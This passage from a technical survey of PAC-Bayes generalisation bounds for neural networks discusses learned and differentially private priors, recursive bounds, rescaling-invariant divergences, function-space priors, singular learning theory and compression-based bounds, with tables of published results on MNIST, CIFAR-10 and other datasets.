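In 2006, Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed learning the prior from one part of the training set and computing the bound on the other. The prior does not depend on the second part, so the standard theorem applies. The posterior can still use all the examples. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed the method further in 2012 for kernel methods, whose priors and posteriors need relatively few parameters.

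If a fraction α of the n examples is used to learn the prior, the bound measures training error on only the remaining (1 − α)n examples and divides the KL divergence by (1 − α)n instead of n. Using half the data for the prior therefore doubles the contribution of each nat of divergence. Apart from small terms, the split helps only if it reduces the divergence to less than 1 − α times its previous value. Ambroladze and colleagues found that it did not always help.

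The confidence term also grows as fewer examples are left for the bound. For a randomised network with an error of 20 per cent on those examples, δ = 0.05 and zero divergence, kl inversion gives a bound of about 20.8 per cent with 45,000 examples left and about 22.3 per cent with 5,000. Once the prior is good enough to make the divergence negligible, using more data for the prior loosens the bound unless it also lowers the error.

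Dziugaite and colleagues measured this trade-off for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of examples. They trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part, with the same starting weights and the same initial batches. Training on some of the same data made the final weights much more similar. They then divided the squared distance between the two sets of weights by the number of examples left for the bound. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this ratio was lowest when more than 20 per cent of the data was used for the prior. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the best share was below 10 per cent.

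When they centred the posterior on the weights found by ordinary training, their best bound on ten-class MNIST was about 11 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the best published bound at the time. Training for longer loosened the bound, apparently because the extra steps added variation that could not be predicted from the prior. They also optimised the bound directly, as in the 2017 experiment, and the test error then kept falling as the prior received more of the data, up to about 90 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the deep network ResNet-20 reached an error of about 20 per cent with a bound of about 23 per cent, while ordinary training gave an error of about 16 per cent.

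In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues obtained still lower values. They trained the prior's centre in the ordinary way on part of the data, with dropout (randomly switching off units) to prevent overfitting. They then trained the posterior on all the data, using an objective derived from a PAC-Bayes bound. The table gives their results in per cent, all obtained with the same objective.

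| Network | Data used for the prior | Test error at the prior's centre | Test error of the randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 87.92 | 9.21 | 31.55 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 94.78 | 5.13 | 21.65 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.88 | 16.68 | 21.74 |
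| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.90 | 14.63 | 18.06 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, learning the prior reduced the divergence from 0.1039 to 0.0001 nats per example, far more than the halving needed to make up for splitting the data. On CIFAR-10, raising the share of data used to learn the prior from 50 to 70 per cent tightened the bound, even though only 15,000 examples remained for computing it. Much of this improvement came from a better network, since the test error fell by two percentage points.

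The table also shows that the posterior improves little on a prior learned from data. On MNIST, the posterior's test error equals the error at the prior's centre, and on CIFAR-10 it is at most 0.3 points lower. This is the basis of the objection that a learned prior only repeats a held-out test.

A posterior that moves further from the prior can be more accurate but have a looser bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found this when they penalised the divergence less for a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, using a prior trained on half the data. The test error fell from 24.5 to 23.1 per cent, while the bound rose from 30.3 to 37.3 per cent. When they used a data-free prior and almost removed the divergence penalty for the convolutional network on MNIST, the test error fell from 5.1 to 3.1 per cent and the bound rose from 21.7 to 28.2 per cent.

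### Using every example twice

Splitting the data keeps the prior independent of the examples used to compute the bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, instead let the prior depend on all the examples, but use differential privacy to limit its dependence on each one. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). With a small ε, the prior can reflect general features of the data but hardly any details of a particular example.

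For a prior P(S) chosen in this way, the kl form becomes

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P(S)) + log(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε·√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

The last two terms are the penalty for using the data twice. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, they add 0.0056, equivalent to about 340 nats. With ε = 1 they add 0.51, which alone would raise the bound to about 40 per cent at zero training error. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) uses a version of the theorem with a larger penalty, about 2ε². The penalty is therefore small only if the prior depends very weakly on the data.

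A suitable private method draws the prior's centre from a distribution that only mildly favours weights with low training loss. Exact draws are impractical for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy approximated them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They proved that the bound still holds, with a small correction, if the approximation is close enough. They could not measure how close it was, so their computed bounds assume that it was close enough.

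On MNIST, their tightest bound was 21 per cent, for a randomised network with a test error of 12 per cent. Making the posterior fit the data more closely lowered the test error to 7 and then 6 per cent, but raised the bound to 35 and then 65 per cent. An earlier bound by Guy Lever, François Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor gave 26 per cent in the first case and was vacuous in the other two. It replaces the divergence with an upper limit that holds for every data source, including one with random labels, so the limit is no lower when the data are easy.

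Simple splitting has done far better in practice. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained the 2.79 per cent bound in the table for a network with the same layer sizes, whose test error was about 2 per cent. Halving the sample loosened their bound much less than the privacy requirement loosened Dziugaite and Roy's.

### Building the prior in stages

When the data are split between learning the prior and computing the bound, the bound takes no account of how much data went into the prior. A prior learned from 30,000 examples gives the same bound as an identical prior that was guessed. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, compares this to a leak, because information about how far to trust a posterior is lost each time it becomes the next prior.

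Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, stop the leak by writing the true error of the posterior as

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γ·R(P)] + γ·R(P),

where P is a prior learned from the first part of the data and γ is a number between 0 and 1, set to ½ in their experiments. To bound R(P), they treat P as a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior. A posterior may depend on the data, so this bound can use all the examples, including those from which P was learned.

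The expression in brackets is called the excess loss. Its bound uses P as the prior, and therefore only examples that were not used to choose P. If γ·R(P) is close to R(Q), the excess loss tends to vary less than the error, which allows a tighter estimate. The ordinary kl form cannot exploit this low variance, because the excess loss on a single example can take four values (−½, 0, ½ or 1) instead of two. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrite the excess loss as a sum of three binary quantities and apply the kl form to each.

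The same step also applies to P, whose own prior came from a smaller part of the data. With eight stages on MNIST, the parts grew from 469 images to 30,000, and the bound fell from 61.2 per cent after the first stage to 15.8 per cent after the last. Each stage carries over only half of the previous bound, so the crude early stages add little to the final one. The final bound is half of the seventh, or 8.3 points, plus about 7.4 points for the last excess loss.

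Wu and colleagues compared this procedure with several alternatives. One, by Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues, also uses an excess loss, but measures it against a single predictor trained on the first half of the data. The results are again in per cent.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 33.5 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
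| Prior from half the data | 37.1 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| The same, with excess loss | 15.1 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Recursion, two stages | 13.9 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 40.4 |
| Recursion, eight stages | 9.7 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 24.2 |

Recursion needs several stages to be worthwhile, because with two its bound is looser than that of Mhammedi's method. The results are also less impressive when compared with other work. The network with a prior learned from half the data misclassified 37.1 per cent of test images in this comparison, against about 2 per cent for the same split in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Recursion made better use of the data than its rivals in this set-up, but its bound of 15.8 per cent is far above the 2.79 per cent that a single split had already achieved on MNIST.

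### Tighter bounds with a data-free prior

Some recent work leaves the prior at the random starting weights and improves the search for a posterior. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from the fact that training needs a formula with a usable gradient, which usually means a looser substitute for kl inversion. A substitute that overstates the cost of divergence keeps the posterior too close to the prior. Writing K for the complexity term, they propose

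R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2·r(Q)·K).

In the earlier example with a training error of 3 per cent and K = 0.02, this gives a bound of 8.5 per cent. The objective used to produce the table of results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gives 9 per cent, the square-root form gives 13 per cent, and exact inversion gives 7.7 per cent. García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to compute the gradient of the exact inversion, so no substitute is needed.

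On MNIST with a fully connected network, the older objective gave a bound of 42.5 per cent and the new formula gave 33.5 per cent. Both bounds come from exact inversion at the end, so the improvement is due to a better posterior. The new formula's posterior was about twice as far from the prior in KL divergence, but its training error was 17.4 per cent, down from 30.1. With a training loss closer to the error count and a tuned weight on the KL divergence, either formula gave a bound of 31.5 per cent.

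That last figure is no better than the 31.55 per cent that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for the same architecture five years earlier. Two groups with different tuning arrived at almost the same value, which suggests that better optimisation would do little more to tighten the bound for this network with a mean-field posterior and a prior at the starting weights. Learning the prior from half the data had reduced the bound to less than a tenth of that value.

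On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained an error bound of 73.8 per cent for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights, against 90 per cent for random guessing. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. This is true only for data-free priors, because learned priors had already given bounds of about 18 and 23 per cent. For larger networks, the optimised posterior stayed at the prior, so the network learned nothing. They attribute this to a divergence that grows with the total number of weights, although a trained network effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

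## The view that weights are the wrong thing to measure

Some researchers object to comparing distributions over weights at all. A network's error depends only on the function it computes, and many different weight settings compute the same function. A bound based on weights therefore penalises differences between networks that give the same outputs on every input.

The proof of the bound does not need this charge. It applies the change of measure to the generalisation gap, which is the same for any two weight settings that compute the same function. The proof therefore also works with the distributions over functions that Q and P produce. Writing these as Q̄ and P̄, Dziugaite and Roy note that

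KL(Q̄‖P̄) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

This follows from the data-processing inequality, which holds that putting two distributions through the same map never makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to four weight settings, two of which compute a function f and two a function g. A posterior concentrated on one of the settings for f has a KL divergence from the prior of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it leaves out the choice between two settings that compute the same function.

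Dziugaite and Roy regard the divergence between functions as the ideal quantity, but find it hard to approximate because the set of functions is so complicated. Different weights can compute the same function, and later work has either removed one source of this duplication at a time or estimated the probability of the right functions directly. The duplication comes from the network's architecture, not from symmetries of the task, such as images that keep their label when rotated.

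### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU network with one hidden neuron and no biases computes f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). For any positive number a, multiplying w₁ by a and dividing w₂ by a leaves this function unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use this network to show that the divergence can nevertheless grow without limit. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Their posterior is centred on the weights, with noise on each weight as large as the weight itself. After rescaling, the formula for Gaussians gives

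KL(Q‖P) = (a²w₁² + w₂²/a²)/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/|w₁w₂|).

With w₁ = w₂ = σ = 1, this is a² + 1/a² − 1. The divergence is 1 nat at a = 1, 99 nats at a = 10 and about 10,000 nats at a = 100. With 1,000 training examples, the last value would add 224 percentage points to the square-root form of the bound, although the network has only two weights and its behaviour has not changed.

The distance term on its own has the same weakness. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that rescaling can push two weight vectors arbitrarily far apart without changing the function either one computes.

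Rescaling also affects how much noise a network seems to tolerate. Many researchers have linked good generalisation to flat minima, meaning weight settings around which the training error changes slowly. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that a suitable rescaling turns a flat minimum into a sharp one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) cite this result in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* as a reason to define flatness carefully. In the one-neuron network, the product w₁w₂ sets the slope of the function. If both weights are 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each changes the slope by about 0.14. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the function is the same, but the same noise changes the slope by about 1. Under a bound that uses one noise level for all weights, the second network would therefore seem to tolerate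 only about a seventh as much noise as the first.

### Removing the cost of rescaling

Rouchouse and colleagues replace the weights with a description that rescaling does not change. They call the map from weights to this description a lift, and require only that the description still determine the network's function. Their main example lists the product of the weights along every path from input to output. For the one-neuron network, the only entry is w₁w₂. Giving the neuron a bias b adds a second entry, w₂b, as in an example in *Path-conditioned training* (2026).

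The lift also records the sign of each weight, because the products alone do not fully determine the network's function. The weight settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same product, but the first network returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, while the second does the reverse.

The usual PAC-Bayes proof still works when the lifted distributions replace Q and P, and by the data-processing inequality, the new divergence is no larger than the old one. Some PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and lifting can increase this distance. Rouchouse and colleagues compare the weight settings (3, 3) and (0, 0), which are 6 units apart before lifting and 11 afterwards.

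Choosing the best rescaling gives two other divergences that lie between the lifted divergence and the original one. The table lists all four from smallest to largest, and each gives a valid bound.

| Divergence | Freedom allowed | Computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted | all rescalings treated as one network | not in general |
| Best random rescaling | each neuron's factor may be random and depend on the weights | not in general |
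| Best fixed rescaling | one factor per neuron | yes |
| Original | none | yes, from the formula |

The lifted divergence cannot be calculated exactly because the product of several Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight give products that depend on each other. Finding the best random rescaling would require searching over every way the factors could depend on the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether the divergence under that rescaling equals the lifted one.

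The best fixed rescaling needs no new theorem. Rescaling the prior has the same effect on the divergence as applying the inverse rescaling to the posterior, so the prior can stay as it was. The ordinary bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including the rescaled ones, so the analyst can choose the factors after training without adding a penalty to the bound.

To find the factors, consider one neuron with N_in incoming weights, counting its bias, and N_out outgoing weights. Let I and O be the sums of their mean squares under the posterior. Multiplying the incoming weights by a and dividing the outgoing ones by a changes the divergence to

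(a²I + O/a²)/(2σ²) − (N_in − N_out)·log a,

plus a constant. The first term keeps the weights within the prior's range. The second arises because rescaling also widens the noise on one side of the neuron and narrows it on the other. If both sides have equally many weights, the best factor makes the two sums of squares equal. Otherwise the best a² solves a quadratic equation.

The algorithm, block coordinate descent, applies this solution to each neuron in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, so it has a single minimum, which the algorithm approaches from any starting point. In a layered network, the algorithm can update all the odd-numbered layers together and then all the even-numbered ones.

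They tested the method on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images, and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and halved the bound, which brought some vacuous bounds below 100 per cent. The bounds were still far above the measured errors, which were 2 to 4 per cent on MNIST and 14 per cent on CIFAR-10.

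Some of the improvement probably reflects a poor choice of prior. On MNIST, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior had a standard deviation of 0.03. For the earlier example network, with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, these values give a divergence of about 306,000 nats, again assuming that training moved a typical weight by 0.04. The best rescaling multiplies each hidden neuron's incoming weights by about 20 and lowers the divergence to about 59,000 nats, mainly because it widens the noise on 785 incoming weights per neuron and narrows it on only 10 outgoing ones.

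Choosing the prior's width from a list fixed in advance, as Dziugaite and Roy did, would lower the divergence to about 52,000 nats without any rescaling. Rescaling would then lower it no further in this example, because all the weights have the same typical size. It should help more when weights differ in size between layers or neurons. The CIFAR-10 experiment varied the prior's standard deviation, but it does not settle how much rescaling would help in that case. Rouchouse and colleagues drew the standard deviations uniformly between 0.01 and 1, so about nine in ten would have exceeded 0.1.

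### Reordering hidden units

Swapping hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but the number of orderings is finite, which limits how much the bound can overcharge for them. Take a posterior Q for a network with 600 hidden units in one layer, and let Q_mix be the distribution that results from drawing weights from Q and then shuffling the units at random. Both give the same distribution over functions. If the prior assigns equal probability to every ordering of the same weights, Dziugaite and Roy prove that

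KL(Q_mix‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q_mix).

The last term is the saving. The density of Q_mix is an average over 600! orderings, one of which is the original, so it is at least the density of Q divided by 600!. The saving is therefore at most log 600!, the limit of about 3,240 nats given earlier. It reaches this maximum only if the noise is too small to make one ordering look like another.

The saving of 3,240 nats is not available for the bound of 16.1 per cent that Dziugaite and Roy computed. Their prior does not satisfy the condition, because it was centred on the random starting weights, which distinguish the units from one another. If the saving did apply, their divergence would fall from 5,144 nats to about 1,900, and the bound to about 9.5 per cent. A prior centred on zero satisfies the condition, but by the earlier estimate its divergence would be about 100,000 nats, and the saving would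 reduce that by only 3 per cent. The saving is at most 5.4 nats per hidden unit, and each unit has nearly 800 weights.

### A prior over functions

Rescaling and reordering are only two of the ways in which different weights can give the same function. Another approach is to ask how often a network with random weights would classify the whole training set correctly. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a posterior that is simply the prior restricted to weight settings with no training errors. The divergence is then log(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the prior probability of that set. Bayesian statisticians call P(U) the marginal likelihood. With n training examples, the bound becomes

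R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−(log(1/P(U)) + log(2n/δ))/(n − 1)).

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, attribute the strength of this bound to the move from weights to functions, but for this posterior the divergence from the prior is the same over weights as over functions. The posterior keeps the prior's relative probabilities among weight settings that compute the same function, so distinguishing between those settings adds nothing to the divergence. The advantage over earlier bounds thus comes from the posterior's shape, which includes every reordering and rescaling of the weights that fits the data, whereas a Gaussian covers a single neighbourhood.

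The bound is low only if random networks produce the right labels more often than coin tosses would. If each label were an independent coin toss, P(U) would be 2⁻ⁿ and the bound would be about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks compute some functions far more often than others. They sampled the weights of a small network with seven binary inputs, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The observed frequencies fitted a curve that spans about 39 orders of magnitude when extended to all functions. All the frequent functions were simple, as measured by how far a compression algorithm could shorten their tables of outputs.

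#### Estimating the probability

Direct sampling cannot measure P(U) for thousands of images, because random weights would practically never label them all correctly. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead treat the random network as a Gaussian process, which it approaches as its width grows. In this limit, its outputs on any fixed set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend only on the images, the architecture and the variance of the random weights. P(U) is then the probability that every output falls on the correct side of zero. This probability has no simple formula, so they estimate it by expectation propagation, which replaces the condition on each label with an approximate Gaussian factor.

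The table shows their results as percentages for 10,000 training images. Each task was to separate the first five classes from the last five.

| Data | Network | Test error | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0 | 48.5 |
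| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The fully connected network's bound on MNIST is close to the 16.1 per cent that Dziugaite and Roy obtained on the same task, but it used less than a fifth of the data. The bound of 13.4 per cent corresponds to about 0.14 nats per image, compared with 0.69 for coin tosses. On CIFAR-10, the figure for the fully connected network was 0.73 nats per image, so its prior made the true labels slightly less likely than coin tosses would.

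Valle-Pérez and Louis later extended the method to 19 architectures and five sets of images, including much deeper networks, and again obtained non-vacuous bounds.

#### Why the estimate exceeds the test error

The way P(U) builds up partly explains the remaining excess. P(U) is the probability of getting the first label right, times the probability of getting the second right after learning the first, and so on. The divergence per example is therefore roughly the average error over all of learning, including the early stages when the network had learned from few examples.

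Valle-Pérez and Louis make this precise for the case where the error falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. For large n, the bound falls at the same rate as the error. If the predicted probability of error does not vary too much between examples, the bound is 1/(1 − α) times the error, or twice the error when α = 0.5.

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the ratio of bound to error is 5.8. This factor alone would explain that ratio only if α were about 0.83. Errors concentrated on a few hard images could also raise the ratio, because an example's contribution to the bound grows faster than its probability of error.

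#### Objections to the approximation

A guarantee requires a reliable lower limit on P(U), and expectation propagation provides only an estimate. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that it appears to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bound too low. On 1,000 images, its estimate of log P(U) was within about 10 per cent of a cruder method's, although both methods could share an error. A 10 per cent error in log P(U) would raise the bound from 13.4 to 14.6 per cent, so the effect may be modest.

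The infinite-width approximation agreed well with a real network in a direct comparison, but the comparison covered only ten images. The approximation also removes the network's width from the calculation, so the bound cannot reflect any effect of width.

Valle Pérez and colleagues consider a different assumption the most in need of testing, namely that stochastic gradient descent behaves like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. The bound applies to random draws, but stochastic gradient descent might favour some networks. They compared the two on the small network with binary inputs and found that individual functions had similar probabilities under both, with some scatter. They had to use modified training methods for this test because the ordinary method did not reach zero training error.

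They also found that, after ordinary training, the variance of the weights was about a tenth of what they had assumed for the prior. With the measured variances, the bound was above 50 per cent however many of the training labels they randomised. The original prior is still valid, because the theorem allows any prior chosen in advance, but the measurement casts doubt on whether it describes the networks that training finds.

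Valle-Pérez and Louis weakened the assumption by proving a version of the bound for single networks. It covers all but a fraction γ of the networks that fit the data, weighted by the prior, and adds only log(1/γ) to the complexity term. Excluding 1 per cent adds 4.6 nats, which is negligible for 10,000 examples. Gradient descent then need not sample evenly, as long as it does not systematically pick networks from the excluded 1 per cent.

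### The volume near a minimum

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory can be used to calculate such probabilities from the shape of the error near its minimum. The weight settings whose true error is within ε of the lowest possible form a region. If the error rises quadratically in all d directions, this region is about √ε wide in each, so its prior probability shrinks as ε^(d/2). Directions in which the error stays constant add nothing to the exponent. More generally, apart from logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks as ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the learning coefficient, usually written λ. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), ℓ is never more than d/2 and is often less.

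In the one-neuron network, for example, if the correct slope is 1, the squared error is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. This curve consists of all the rescalings of one network. The error rises only when the weights move off the curve, so ℓ is ½ instead of 1.

Rescaling alone therefore lowers ℓ by only ½ per hidden neuron. In the example network with 101,770 weights and 128 hidden neurons, that would lower ℓ by 64 from a maximum of 50,885. A large reduction has to come from other flat directions, such as those that appear when the network has more neurons than the task requires.

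#### What a small coefficient would do to the bound

Suppose that the posterior is the prior restricted to the region within ε of the lowest error. Its divergence is log(1/P(region)), or ℓ·log(1/ε) plus a constant. When the lowest error is near zero, the bound is roughly

ε + (ℓ·log(1/ε) + constant)/n.

A smaller region has a lower error but a higher divergence. The bound is smallest at ε = ℓ/n, where it is about ℓ·log n/n for large n. If every direction in weight space mattered, the bound would be about d·log n/(2n), which is proportional to the number of weights, d.

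With 60,000 examples, log n is 11. To stay within the earlier limit of 1,190 nats, ℓ could be at most about 110, ignoring the constant. For the example network, this is less than 1/400 of the maximum.

In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) prove a bound of this form for the Gibbs posterior at finite n. The bound limits the posterior's average excess error to a multiple of (ℓ·log n + log(2/δ) + C)/n, where C does not depend on n. For ReLU networks, they assume that a smaller ReLU network, plus noise, generated the data. Then ℓ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the same function, however large the trained network is.

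The large constants undo much of this benefit. For squared error with outputs between −1 and 1, the factor in front is at least 128 even without noise, while the excess error is at most 4. The bound is therefore vacuous unless ℓ·log n is below n/32, which for 60,000 examples means ℓ below about 170. A network with 784 inputs and a single hidden neuron has 787 weights, which guarantees only that ℓ is at most 393.5. With ℓ at that limit, the bound would be vacuous even if C were zero.

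C may also bring back the dependence on network size. Wang and Yang do not specify C for neural networks, but they estimate it for a simpler problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. Their estimate for that problem grows faster than the number of parameters.

#### From the coefficient to a guarantee

Nobody seems to have used the learning coefficient to compute a guarantee for a trained network. Wang and Yang give formulas but no numerical bounds. The coefficient depends on the true error, so it cannot be calculated directly from the training data. Researchers instead estimate a local version from the weights around a trained solution, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives evidence that such estimates are accurate for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU units. A guarantee would require proven upper limits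 on both ℓ and C. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and does not directly describe stochastic gradient descent.

Measured learning curves are also hard to reconcile with a fixed ℓ, for which the divergence grows as log n and the error falls roughly as 1/n. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite large experiments in which the error fell more slowly, as n^(−α), with smaller values of α for more complex data. If α is 0.5, going from 10,000 to 60,000 examples multiplies the divergence by about 2.4, whereas a fixed ℓ would multiply it by 1.2. At these sample sizes, a network probably uses more of its weights as additional examples provide more detail, so no single value of ℓ would describe it.

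## The view that trained networks have short descriptions

If a trained network uses far fewer dimensions than it has weights, it should also have a short description. Compression bounds turn this idea into a guarantee without estimating any volume or learning coefficient. The analyst writes the trained network to a file, makes the file as small as possible and counts the bits. On this view, other bounds are vacuous because their complexity penalty counts millions of separate weights when a much shorter description would do.

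### From file size to a bound

Suppose that a decoding program, fixed before the data arrive, turns strings of bits into networks, and that no valid string is the beginning of another. A fair coin that produces one bit per toss spells out a given string of b bits with probability 2^(−b), and it cannot spell out two valid strings at once. These probabilities therefore add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. If the posterior puts all its mass on one network with a b-bit string, then

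KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(h)) ≤ b·log 2 ≈ 0.693·b nats.

The usual theorem then applies, and its guarantee covers one fixed network instead of a randomised one.

Ordinary files do not meet the condition, because nothing in the bits marks where a file ends. There are 2^b files of b bits, so giving each a mass of 2^(−b) would use up the whole prior on one length. The analyst has to divide the prior among the possible lengths, which adds a small overhead. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest equal shares for 2^72 lengths, which adds 72 bits, or 50 nats, to every file. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give shorter lengths larger shares, which adds only about 2·log b nats.

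For a file of 4,000 bits (500 bytes), with 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bits contribute 2,773 nats, the length overhead 17 and the confidence term 9. The complexity term is therefore 2,798/60,000, or about 0.047. If the network makes no training errors, kl inversion gives an error bound of 4.6 per cent. With a training error of 4 per cent, the bound is 12.9 per cent.

An uncompressed network gives a much worse bound. At 32 bits per weight, the earlier example network with 101,770 weights takes up about 3.3 million bits, and the square-root form allows a gap of 434 percentage points. Even at one bit per weight and with no training errors, the bound on the error rate would be 69 per cent. To keep the gap to 10 points, the description would have to fit within the 1,190 nats derived earlier, which is about 215 bytes.

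The file doesn't have to include anything fixed before the data arrive, including the architecture, the decoding program and the seed that generates the random starting weights, but it must record any choice made afterwards. For example, if the analyst tries eight training settings and keeps the one with the lowest bound, recording which one it was adds 3 bits.

### Noise stability, pruning and quantisation

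Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, revived this old idea for deep networks. Their theorem concerns a trained network f and a simpler network g with q parameters, each of which can take r values. There are r^q such networks, so picking one costs q·log r nats. If the scores of g stay within γ of those of f on every training example, then with high probability the true error of g is at most

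(fraction of training examples on which f has a margin of γ or less) + constant·√(q·log r/n).

To find the simpler network, they studied how noise passes through the trained one. In VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with a length 10 per cent of the input's. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal as it passed through later layers, whereas the product of spectral norms allows for it to grow at every layer. They attribute this to the signal lining up with the few directions that a layer stretches strongly, while random noise spreads over all directions, most of which the layer stretches little. They therefore compressed each layer with a random procedure whose errors resemble such noise. Because later layers damp these errors, the network can be compressed more than a worst-case analysis would permit.

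Arora and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, but Zhou and colleagues list them as vacuous even for MNIST. The theorem also covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the original network.

Zhou and colleagues instead used compression methods developed to fit networks onto small devices. They trained LeNet-5, which has 431,000 weights, on MNIST. They then pruned the network by setting all but 1.5 per cent of its weights to zero, and quantised the rest so that each took one of 16 shared values. The resulting file was 8.1 KB, where 1 KB is 8,192 bits. The 6,500 or so surviving weights take up only about 3.2 KB at 4 bits each, so most of the file records which weights survived.

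Adding Gaussian noise to the surviving weights reduced the network's effective size by a further 1.9 KB, to 6.2 KB. Many neighbouring networks then do equally well, so the bound does not have to count the bits needed to tell them apart. The resulting error bound was 46 per cent.

The same approach gave the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For SqueezeNet, a small network that its designers had already compressed to 0.47 MB, the bound on the error rate was 98.6 per cent, just below the 99.9 per cent expected from random guessing. For MobileNet, another compact network, Zhou and colleagues pruned two-thirds of the weights and reached an effective size of 350 KB. The bound was 96.5 per cent, although the network misclassified 35 per cent of its training images. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp bound would need a file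 of about 30 KB.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning wastes bits on the positions of the surviving weights. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by restricting where training could go. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers, with d far smaller than the number of weights. Training changes only w. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only w. The dimension d can also suit the task, since harder tasks need more dimensions for a good fit.

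The next step is to round the entries of w to a few levels. Lotfi and colleagues trained the levels together with w, so that the rounded network still fitted the data. Finally, they applied arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes. For L levels, the file takes at most about

d·H + L·(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the levels, or roughly the average number of bits per entry. The part with L stores the levels and their frequencies. For MNIST they used d = 1,000 and L = 7. Seven levels need at most 2.81 bits per entry, so the whole file has about 3,000 bits, or 0.4 KB.

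The table compares this method with pruning followed by the same quantisation and coding. The bounds are percentages, and the prior uses no training data.

| Data | Subspace file (KB) | Bound | Pruned file (KB) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6 | 6.5 | 47.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 | 32.8 | 3.5 | 54.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.3 | 36.1 | 4.3 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 100.0 |
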